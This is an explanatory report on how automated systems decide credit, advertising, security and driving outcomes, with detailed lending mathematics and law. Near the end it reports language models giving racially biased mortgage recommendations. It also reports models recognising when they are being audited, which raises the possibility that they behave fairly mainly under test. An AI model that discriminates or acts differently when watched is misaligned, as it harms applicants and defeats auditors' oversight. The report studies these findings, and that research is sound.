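# AI systems that make decisions in credit, marketing, security and driving, and how they are checked

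## What counts as an automated decision, and what checking one involves

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a situation that software makes and carries out without a human approving the individual case. Lenders use such software to refuse loans, advertising platforms use it to choose who sees a job advert, security teams use it to lock accounts and identify faces in a crowd, and robotaxi companies use it to drive. Most of it consists of narrow statistical models that each estimate one thing from past cases, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are now starting to make these decisions too.

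### Legal definitions, and the word "agent"

Legal definitions are narrower. The main UK text is the amended British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the UK GDPR. Its Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated when "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The accompanying rules apply only if the decision is also significant, meaning it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. As the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they allow such decisions subject to safeguards, whereas the previous rules generally banned them, with narrow exceptions.

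Whether a decision is significant can depend on whom it affects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the draft gives the example of a frozen bank account, which is serious for some customers but not others. It encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart.

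Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a human reviewer counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations exclude firewalls and anti-malware tools only where these do not replace human decision-making, so security software that locks people out by itself may still be covered. Both laws concern personal information, so a driverless car's decision to brake does not fit easily under either, and vehicle safety regulators deal with it instead.

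An AI agent is software that takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out towards a goal, though the term has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that the leading AI companies still define the term differently. OpenAI's definition covers systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's older textbook definition, cited in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), is much wider and covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Under that definition, a fraud model that locks an account and a driverless car are both agents.

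The wide sense of "automated decision" suits credit, marketing, security and driving, because a customer who loses access to an account is in the same position whichever kind of software did it. The kind of software matters a good deal to a tester, though, because a narrow model has few possible outputs. The language-model agents catalogued in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) accept loosely worded instructions and choose their own tools, so nobody can list in advance everything they might do.

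### How much a person is involved

Organisations arrange human involvement in roughly three ways. In some systems, a person approves each case before anything happens, as when a loan officer reads the score and the file, then signs. In others, the software's decisions take effect without approval while a person watches and can intervene, as when a security analyst reconnects a computer that the software has cut off. In many, somebody looks at a decision only after a complaint or a crash. A decision is automated if nobody approves the individual case, even if somebody is watching.

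Engineers have long used finer scales than this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for controlling undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, from one where the user directs every action to one where the user only observes. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much freedom its operator has allowed it.

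A person can also approve a decision without really making it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on software that scores job applicants, where most employers believed that their managers were making the decisions. It describes a manager who can see every candidate's answers and red, amber or green rating, but who reads the green candidates' answers closely and only glances at the red ones' before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. A single recruitment round can therefore include both solely automated decisions and decisions made by a person.

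### From data to action

Automated decisions follow the same steps in all four sectors. A model turns data into a prediction or a score. A rule converts the score into a choice, often using a threshold, which is the score above or below which the system acts. Then the action follows. A group of US agencies described the modelling step in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), writing that many systems find patterns in large amounts of data and then apply them to new data.

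| Sector | Data in | Prediction or score | Threshold or rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Application and credit history | Chance of default | Cut-off score, price bands | Approve, price or refuse |
| Marketing | A user's past activity, the advert itself | Chance of a click or purchase | Ranking against competing adverts | Show one advert and not another |
| Security | Log records, camera images | Likelihood of an attack, or similarity to a stored face | Alarm threshold | Block, lock out or alert staff |
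| Driving | Camera, radar and other sensor readings | Where nearby people and vehicles will go | Safety rules, comparison of possible manoeuvres | Steer, brake or accelerate |

People set the threshold, which is separate from the model. Two banks could buy the same model, set different thresholds and refuse different applicants. Anyone investigating a bad decision therefore has to ask whether the data were wrong, the model's estimate was inaccurate, or the estimate was reasonable but the threshold was too strict.

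In credit, software now handles many loans from application to approval. More than 100 banks and credit unions use models from Upstart, a US company. Upstart (2026) reported 574,089 loans in the third quarter of 2026 and said that more than 90% of its loans involve no human intervention on its side. The loan count excludes applicants the software turned down.

Advertisers choose an audience, and the platform then decides which members of that audience see the advert. The platform makes this second choice, called ad delivery, each time a page or feed has room for an advert. If the advert is for a job, each choice matters little by itself, but thousands of them together determine who hears about the job.

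Security covers computer networks and physical spaces. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which had a security team of nine. From 2020, a special router handled some of the alerts automatically, for example by blocking the internet addresses behind them. In shops and streets, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, a stored set of faces.

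A driverless car runs on an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped city. Operators usually state the scale of their service in miles driven with no human at the wheel, and crash comparisons depend on the same figure.

### Why a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

A false positive occurs when a system acts but should not have, and a false negative occurs when it should have acted but did not. If the action is refusing a loan, turning away someone who would have repaid is a false positive, and lending to someone who defaults is a false negative. In driving, braking hard for a drifting plastic bag is a false positive, and failing to stop for a child is a false negative. The terms fit advertising poorly because nobody can say for certain who should have seen a given advert, so researchers compare groups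 of people instead of counting individual mistakes.

How often a system's actions are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the cases it examines that contain what it is looking for. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are real attacks, and a detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The detector will flag about 1,010 events a day, and only about 10 of them, or 1%, will be real attacks.

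| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless event | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The detector raises about 1,010 alarms, and about 10 of them are right. That is roughly 1%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the same answer:

P(attack given alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

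The detector works properly, but harmless events outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces far more false alarms than real ones. If 10% of events were attacks, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A buyer who does not know the base rate of attacks therefore learns little from a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy".

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) was the first paper to calculate how the rarity of intrusions affects the share of security alarms that are right. It assumed a small site with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even if the system detected every intrusion, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be right. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms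 would be right, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about alarms well before the share fell that low.

In the Illinois measurements, Yang and colleagues could tie only 0.01% of alerts to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. When an analyst reviews a benign trigger, it takes a minute. If software blocks the connection automatically, the same trigger cuts off somebody who was doing their job, so what counts as a harmful false positive depends on what happens after the alert. The figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and the proportions will differ elsewhere.

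A security team can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or by writing exclusions, which *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes as permanent changes that stop a rule from firing on activity with an innocent explanation. Either change can let a real attack through. False negatives were already a problem in Illinois, where the network alerts could not have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

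### Five ways of checking

People check automated decisions by testing the system before release, measuring outcomes, giving reasons to the people affected, commissioning or carrying out outside audits, and investigating incidents.

Tests before release need cases with known right answers that resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Yang and colleagues knew of no public test data that modelled failed attacks and harmless activity that triggers alarms, in addition to plain good and bad traffic. A detector with an excellent test score may therefore still give a real security team too many alarms to handle. The tested version also has to be the version in use, and an update can change that overnight. For language-model agents, such tests are often not public. Of the 30 widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

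Once a system is running, its operator can compare its decisions with what happened afterwards. This works only if the operator eventually learns the outcome, both for the cases where the system acted and for those it let pass. The Illinois centre could count its missed attacks because its analysts wrote a forensic report on every compromise that they knew of, and the investigations took 53 days on average. That count leaves out attacks nobody noticed. Lenders, by contrast, find out whether the people they approved repay, but not whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

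Applicants should be given reasons for a decision because they may be the only people who know that the data are wrong. They have to know that a decision was made, and the explanation has to be specific enough to dispute. The US Department of Justice and other agencies wrote in 2024 that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons for a refusal, even if they use a complex model. The UK GDPR goes further for significant automated decisions. Article 22C entitles people to information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Police forces are covered separately by the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which lets them withhold these safeguards to protect an investigation, for example, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Explanations and rights to contest a decision don't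 help someone who was never shown a job advert, because that person has no refusal to question.

An outside audit is a test by people who do not run the system. Usually they feed it controlled inputs, such as two adverts that differ in one respect, and compare the results. They need access to the system, or at least to its outputs, and enough documentation to understand what they are testing. Developers of language-model agents supply little documentation. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and when they asked the companies for corrections, only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Researchers can only request access and documentation, but a regulator may be able to require them, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules provide for the agency's own audits.

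Investigators of an incident start from a known harm and work backwards, so they depend on records. After an attacker broke into a server at the Illinois centre in November 2021, Yang and colleagues could use records to establish that the attacker had connected through a badly configured database at 03:42 and downloaded three files at 03:44. Investigators also need somebody with the power to demand answers and changes. Officials in Texas reported that driverless cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times during the 2025 school year. Some of the incidents came after software updates meant to fix the problem, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1300*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, then questioned the company further, and Waymo recalled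 the software.

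## How a lending model approves, prices or refuses a loan

A lending model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or stop repaying. The lender uses the estimate to refuse the application or set an interest rate. US law bars lenders from using race, but differences between racial groups can still enter the estimates through the data, the choice of inputs and the lender's past decisions.

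### From application to offer

The software uses the applicant's stated income, job and requested loan amount, along with their credit file, which is a credit bureau's record of their past loans and payments. Many lenders also use a credit score, a single number that a scoring company calculates from the file.

Earnest Operations, a US student loan company, processed applications in three stages, according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, its 2025 settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The first two stages included knockout rules, which refuse anyone who does not meet a fixed requirement. Until June 2023, one rule refused anyone without at least a green card, the US permanent residence permit, before they had submitted a full application. The third stage produced a risk score, and applicants with higher scores got better interest rates.

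A knockout rule does not estimate anything. The risk score does, and the traditional way to calculate one is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results up to a total z, and converts the total into a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with a total of −2.2 has an estimated default probability of about 10%. If a missed payment adds 0.5 to the total, the probability rises to about 15%. In a machine learning model, the effect of the same missed payment can depend on everything else in the applicant's file. The model still produces a probability, which the lender uses in the same way.

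### Where the cut-off comes from

Suppose a lender makes 100 if the borrower repays and loses 900 if the borrower defaults. It should lend if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − p) × 100 > p × 900

A loan is expected to make money if the probability of default, p, is less than G / (G + L), where G is the gain if the borrower repays and L is the loss if the borrower defaults. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 900, the cut-off is 100 / 1,000, or 10%, because the gains from nine good loans cover the loss on one bad one.

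Most applicants refused just above the cut-off would have repaid. An applicant with an estimated default probability of 15% is too risky for this lender, yet if the estimate is right, 85 of every 100 such applicants would repay. Those 85 refusals are false positives even though the model estimated the risk correctly. Each one costs the lender only 100, and the formula does not include the harm to the applicant.

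Lenders can charge riskier applicants more instead of refusing them. To break even on average, a lender has to gain at least pL / (1 − p) from each repaid loan, where p is the probability of default and L is the loss if the borrower defaults.

| Estimated default probability | Gain needed to cover a possible loss of 900 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18 |
| 5% | 47 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 15% | 159 |
| 20% | 225 |

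The required gain rises faster than the risk because fewer repaying borrowers must cover more defaults. Collateral also affects the calculation by reducing the loss from a default. If the lender could sell a borrower's car and lose only 400, a gain of 100 would support a cut-off of a 20% chance of default.

An applicant's estimated risk can also change when their file hasn't. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, includes an index of how much the economy adds to the risk of its personal loans. In June 2026 the index was about 1.5, meaning roughly 50% more risk than in baseline conditions. An applicant with an 8% risk in baseline conditions would then have a 12% risk, above a 10% cut-off. Upstart also expected the loans made between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024 to earn less than it had targeted when it priced them.

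### How many loans go through without a person

Upstart counted 91% of all its loans in the first half of 2026 as fully automated. For personal loans, this means that every step is automated, from the first request for a rate to the payment of the money. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, the definition covers only the steps up to approval, because some places require a person to act before the money goes out. The software also checks applicants' income and identity and looks for fraud.

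Upstart reported that 19.2% of the rate requests it believed to be genuine became loans in the same period. The rest include people the system turned down and people who did not want the offer, so these figures do not show how often software alone refuses someone. Upstart plans to stop publishing the share of requests that become loans in 2027 because, it says, the figure no longer reflects how the business is doing.

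Agents built on language models are starting to appear in mortgage lending. In National Mortgage Professional's *Governing AI In The Post–Reg B World* (2026), the lawyer Ronald Gapp describes agents that look up information as they go, work across several stages of an application and make recommendations. Gapp gives no example of a lender that lets an agent make the final decision. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, introduced rules on lenders' use of AI in 2026, and Fannie Mae's also cover lenders' suppliers.

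### Thin credit files

A credit score is less reliable for someone with a thin file, which contains only a few loans or a few years of history. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million US consumers to property records and marketing data, and checked how well a widely used score predicted later defaults. The score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who defaults has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who repays.

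Blattner and Nelson found that changing the model did little to narrow the gap. They tried building separate models for each group, giving minority borrowers more weight in training, and using machine learning on hundreds of items from the files. Differences in what the files contained, such as the number of loans and the variety of accounts, explained about half of the gap.

A noisy score can lead to a refusal even if it is no worse on average. A careful lender gives less weight to a score it knows to be unreliable and relies more on the average risk of similar applicants:

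estimate = w × (risk suggested by the score) + (1 − w) × (average risk)

The weight w is V / (V + N), where V is how much true risk varies between applicants and N is the variance of the noise in the score. Suppose the average risk is 14% and an applicant's score suggests 4%. If V and N are equal, w is one half, the estimate is 9%, and the applicant gets the loan under a 10% cut-off. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise for minority applicants had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large, which makes N 4.84 times as large. The weight drops to 0.17, the estimate rises to 12.3%, and the lender refuses an applicant with the same score. This can happen even if the lender doesn't know anyone's race, because it can see which files are thin. In a group whose average risk is well below the cut-off, noise has the opposite effect and leads the lender to approve some risky people.

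In a simulation of the US mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone reduced the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people who were already worth lending to, so lenders had also been losing business. The simulation left out interest rates and held differences in actual default risk constant. It also covered only one round of decisions, whereas in practice a refusal leaves the applicant with less credit history for the next application.

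### Inputs that stand in for race

Earnest's model for refinancing student loans could produce different results by race without using race as an input. Until September 2017, it used the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education measure of how often borrowers from each college default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and payment record could therefore get different scores because of how often other people from their colleges had defaulted. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

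Such an input is called a proxy variable. Lenders can argue that a college's default rate may help predict whether an applicant will repay, and that a model without it may be less accurate. But someone has to measure both the gain in accuracy and the burden on each group, and according to the office, Earnest had measured neither properly. Earnest's staff had chosen the inputs and weights in its early model because they thought these would predict default, but had no firm procedures for checking. The office also said that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more than others.

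Human judgement did not ensure consistent decisions at Earnest. Until 2018, its underwriters could overrule the model on approvals and prices. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. The office found that some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. It alleged that Earnest later designed a model at least partly to reproduce the underwriters' earlier decisions.

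Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models every year, stop using the cohort default rate and school rankings as inputs, and drop the green card rule if it was still in use. Federal policy has since become more permissive. According to the US law firm Ballard Spahr, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in June 2026 that mortgage and credit card lenders may consider immigration status where it affects an applicant's future income. Considering immigration status in an estimate is still different from refusing everyone in a category before making an estimate.

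### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

A lender never sees how refused applicants would have repaid, so it tends to correct mistakes in applicants' favour, while mistakes against them can last indefinitely. Suppose people in a certain job default 7% of the time, but the lender estimates 15% from a small early sample. If it refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%, it will refuse all of them, collect no new repayment records and keep using 15%. If its estimate had been too low instead, it would have made the loans, seen the defaults and raised the estimate.

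Better record-keeping helps only partly, because repayment history exists only for loans that the lender approved and the applicant accepted. The settlement requires Earnest to keep that history, and to keep the inputs, the model's prediction and the decision for every application. Even repayment history can be misleading when an underwriter overrules the model and approves a loan after learning something reassuring that is not in the data. The loan may well be repaid, and the next model will then underestimate the risk of lending to people with similar files.

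Blattner and Nelson addressed the problem in two ways. First, they checked that approved borrowers who defaulted on their mortgages also tended to default on other debts, such as car loans, and then looked at whether people refused a mortgage had defaulted on such debts. Second, they used the timing of examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend throughout their local communities. Banks approve more mortgages shortly before an examination, so some applicants get loans they would have been refused a few months earlier. Those borrowers' repayment records are good evidence of the risk among people just below the usual standard, but weaker evidence of the risk among people far below it.

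A lender could also approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, accepting some extra defaults. In a related practice, Upstart keeps loans on its own books to test its models on newer products.

Missing repayment outcomes matter when lenders claim that their models expand access to credit. According to Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report*, its model approves 41% more applicants than a traditional one, and 52% more Black applicants, at interest rates about a third lower. Upstart built the traditional model itself, with seven inputs, and trained it on loans from its own platform. The repayment data therefore leaves out everyone Upstart had refused, and another lender's traditional model might do better or worse than this one.

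### When the price causes the default

The break-even table above assumes that an applicant's risk stays the same whatever the lender charges. But a higher interest rate raises the payments, and some borrowers who could have managed the lower payments will default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with this example of a prediction that changes the outcome it is meant to predict.

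Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers would default at the basic price, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the price enough to add 0.2 percentage points to the actual default rate. The lender predicts 8%, raises the price accordingly, and sees 9.6% default. It retrains the model on the new data, predicts 9.6%, and raises the price again, and defaults rise to 9.92%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual default rates settle at 10%, which is 8 / (1 − 0.2).

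At that point the prediction is exactly right, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual defaults would find no error, even though the lender's pricing caused a fifth of the defaults. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it helps to produce gives the same model again. They proved that retraining reaches a stable model if outcomes respond only weakly to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable mathematical shape. Otherwise, the predictions may never settle.

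A stable model is not necessarily the best one available, even when judged only on accuracy. In the paper's coin-flip example, the most accurate model makes more extreme predictions than the stable one. Extreme predictions push the outcomes further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict. A lender that judged its models on accuracy alone could in principle prefer one that drove borrowers into default.

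The theory does not give the size of the effect in real lending, and the authors tested their methods on partly simulated data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey of the field, suggests a partial remedy, which is to predict each person's risk at every possible interest rate instead of a single risk. The lender would need records of similar people who paid different rates, and a lender that always charges risky applicants more has few such records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that cheaper loans might allow some people who used to look risky to repay, which the old data could not have shown.

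### Whether automation has reduced discrimination in mortgages

Researchers have studied mortgages more closely than other loans. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett and colleagues compared the interest rates of borrowers who posed the same credit risk, using mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had taken on or the Federal Housing Administration had insured. Someone other than the lender bears most of the default risk on these loans, so the lender has little risk-related reason to charge such borrowers different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more, a total of over $450 million extra a year.

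Online lenders did not remove the gap. Their gaps were about the same as other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller on FHA mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Software that never receives an applicant's race could still produce such a gap, for instance by charging more in neighbourhoods where people have fewer lenders to choose from.

Racial discrimination appears to be less of a problem in loan approvals than in prices. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application data that included the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which do not take race into account. Minority applicants were less likely to get a favourable recommendation, mainly because they tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. After allowing for the risk factors they could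 observe, Bhutta and colleagues found a remaining gap in refusals of only 1 to 2 percentage points, at least part of which was explained by other risk factors. They concluded that unequal treatment has played a smaller part in recent years than earlier research suggested. But their method takes the credit score as given, and Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that the score is less accurate for minority applicants.

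*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found racial gaps in access to loans even between otherwise identical applicants who dealt with the same loan officer at the same bank. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gaps in access were smaller but the gaps in cost were slightly larger. This is a correlation, and lenders that automate may differ in other ways. The paper also put the overall cost gap at nearly zero, which is hard to reconcile with Bartlett and colleagues' figure.

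A more powerful model may lead lenders to approve more borrowers in every group but charge some groups more. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with both logistic regression and machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to have a lower estimated risk under the machine-learning model. The researchers tried to separate two possible explanations, that the model finds real patterns logistic regression misses and that it works out race from other inputs. They then simulated lenders' decisions with each set of predictions and found that machine learning would raise approvals for every group but could also raise average prices for Black and Hispanic borrowers. An auditor who checked only approvals would see an improvement and miss any rise in prices.

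### Giving mortgage applications to language models

A language model can read a mortgage application and recommend a decision without any special training in lending. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, tested how changing only the applicant's race affected the recommendations. They started with 1,000 real applications from 2022 and varied race and credit score to make 6,000 experimental ones. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates, and the gaps were largest among applicants with low credit scores.

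Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the average racial gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by 60%, according to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*. In an updated version of their study, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps across several generations of models, including when only the applicant's name and location hinted at race. When the models had no information about race, their recommendations closely matched real lenders' decisions.

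*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked five open models for an interest rate, using prompts that stated the applicant's race. Adding details to the prompt, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, generally reduced the racial gap in rates. Four of the five models still had larger gaps than an earlier study had found in actual lending after similar adjustments.

More recent results are less clear. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. The models' decisions were fair, but their internal processing was biased. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only the name. None of the 36 comparisons between groups they had planned in advance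 showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Their test did detect bias of known sizes that they added deliberately, so it could have detected a large effect.

These experiments don't directly contradict Bowen and colleagues' results, since the models, tasks and way of signalling race all differed. Newer models may be fairer. They may also be better at spotting a test, because Vohra and Ravikiran found that the models almost always recognised an audit when its purpose was easy to see. The models gave equal ratings to applications that differed only in race, but they also did so when applications differed only in a hobby. The order of the applications mattered as much as any demographic difference Vohra and Ravikiran measured, with candidates at the top of the list getting an advantage. A lender that asked a model to rank several applicants at once could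 therefore favour whoever was listed first.

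## How credit decisions are explained, tested and challenged

Most lending models are private, so the lender's own staff are usually the first to check them. Applicants see much less of a model than staff do, but a US lender that turns them down must send them its main reasons. Outsiders rarely get to test a lending model, although anyone can send invented applications to a public language model. The law on what a lender must do about an unfavourable test result has recently changed.

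### Validation inside the bank

Banks call their internal check validation. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators give the current US advice in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 document called SR 11-7. Validators ask whether a model's design, data and assumptions make sense, compare its predictions with what later happened, and monitor whether it gets worse as customers or the economy change. They need enough independence to criticise the model and enough authority in the bank to get it changed. Banks that buy models, such as those that use Upstart's, should validate them too, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

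The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Their definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, probably including many knockout rules.

The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, so a bank that used a language model to assess mortgage applications would have to work out its own checks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use these systems. The same bulletin withdrew the office's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

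Validation mainly protects the bank. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a model that predicts defaults well can pass validation even if the bank rejects one group of applicants far more often than another when using it. Comparing predictions with outcomes also misses applicants who were refused credit but would have repaid it.

### How a lender works out its reasons

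The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender to explain a refusal in an adverse action notice. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, set out the requirements in a letter to members of a congressional committee (NCLC, 2026). The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal, and these must describe factors the lender actually considered. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

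Lenders usually explain a decision with phrases from a standard list, called reason codes, such as "too many recent missed payments". With a simple scorecard, a lender can see how many points the applicant lost on each input. A machine learning model doesn't assign fixed points to each input, so the lender needs a way to divide the result among the inputs.

One common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation in a game. In lending, the amount to share out is the difference between the applicant's estimated risk and that of a reference applicant. Suppose a model makes these estimates:

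| Missed payment | High card balance | Estimated default probability |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4% |
| Yes | No | 7% |
| No | Yes | 6% |
| Yes | Yes | 15% |

The estimate is 4% for the reference applicant, who has neither problem, and 15% for the real applicant, who has both. Shapley values divide this difference of 11 percentage points between the two problems. Adding the missed payment first raises the estimate from 4% to 7%, or 3 points. Adding it after the card balance raises the estimate from 6% to 15%, or 9 points. The missed payment's Shapley value is the average of the two, 6 points. The card balance adds 2 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is 5 points. The missed payment is the first reason on the notice because its value is larger.

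With n inputs, the value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is each possible set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the model's estimate when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference values. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the inputs can be added. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software often estimates each input's contribution from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

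Two valid calculations can produce different reasons for the same credit decision, often because they use different reference applicants. Suppose a simple model adds 3 points of risk for each missed payment and 1 point for each tenth of the card limit in use. An applicant has missed two payments and is using 90% of the limit.

| Compared with | Their average record | Due to missed payments | Due to card use |
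|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 missed payment, 40% of limit | 3 points | 5 points |
| Applicants who only just passed | No missed payments, 50% of limit | 6 points | 4 points |

The main reason is card use in the first comparison and missed payments in the second. Under Regulation B's official commentary, lenders may use either comparison for credit-scoring systems. If a model has only two inputs, the applicant would receive both reasons. But a real model may have hundreds of inputs, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The choice of comparison can therefore determine whether the applicant is told about a problem.

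Related inputs cause a different kind of disagreement. Suppose a model looks only at missed payments and estimates a 15% risk for people who have missed one and 5% for everyone else. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, so the average estimate is 10%. Among people with high card balances, 80% have missed one, so their average estimate is 13%. Some versions of the Shapley method use such patterns to fill in unknown inputs. If an applicant has a missed payment and a high balance, the estimate is 5 points above average. These versions attribute 3.5 of those points to the missed payment and 1.5 to the card balance, even though the model never used the balance. Other versions attribute all 5 points to the missed payment. That fits US law better, since a notice has to describe factors that the lender considered.

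Applicants cannot tell from either calculation what would have got them the loan. With a 10% cut-off, the applicant in the first example would have been approved without the missed payment (at 6%) or without the high balance (at 7%), but the values of 6 and 5 do not show that either change would have been enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed credit refusals involving AI in two circulars that it has since withdrawn. In 2022 it wrote that a lender must give accurate, specific reasons even if it says its technology is too opaque to understand. In 2023 it added that specific reasons matter especially when a model uses data that applicants would not expect, such as information from outside their application or credit file. Both circulars were part of a mass withdrawal that, according to NCLC, was not based on their merits. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act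 and Regulation B, however, and the bureau did not change that part of the regulation when it rewrote other parts in 2026.

An applicant can use a notice to find a mistake in the data. If the lender used a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to send a notice naming the company that supplied the report. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of their file from that company. But many courts have ruled that individuals cannot sue a lender for failing to send this notice.

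### Looking for a fairer model at Upstart

Even if every notice is accurate, someone has to compare groups to find out whether a model refuses one of them more often. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, tested Upstart's lending model in this way from December 2020 to March 2024. The Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, had reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for Upstart loans than similar applicants. Upstart disputed the finding but agreed to the testing with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The firm's final report was *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

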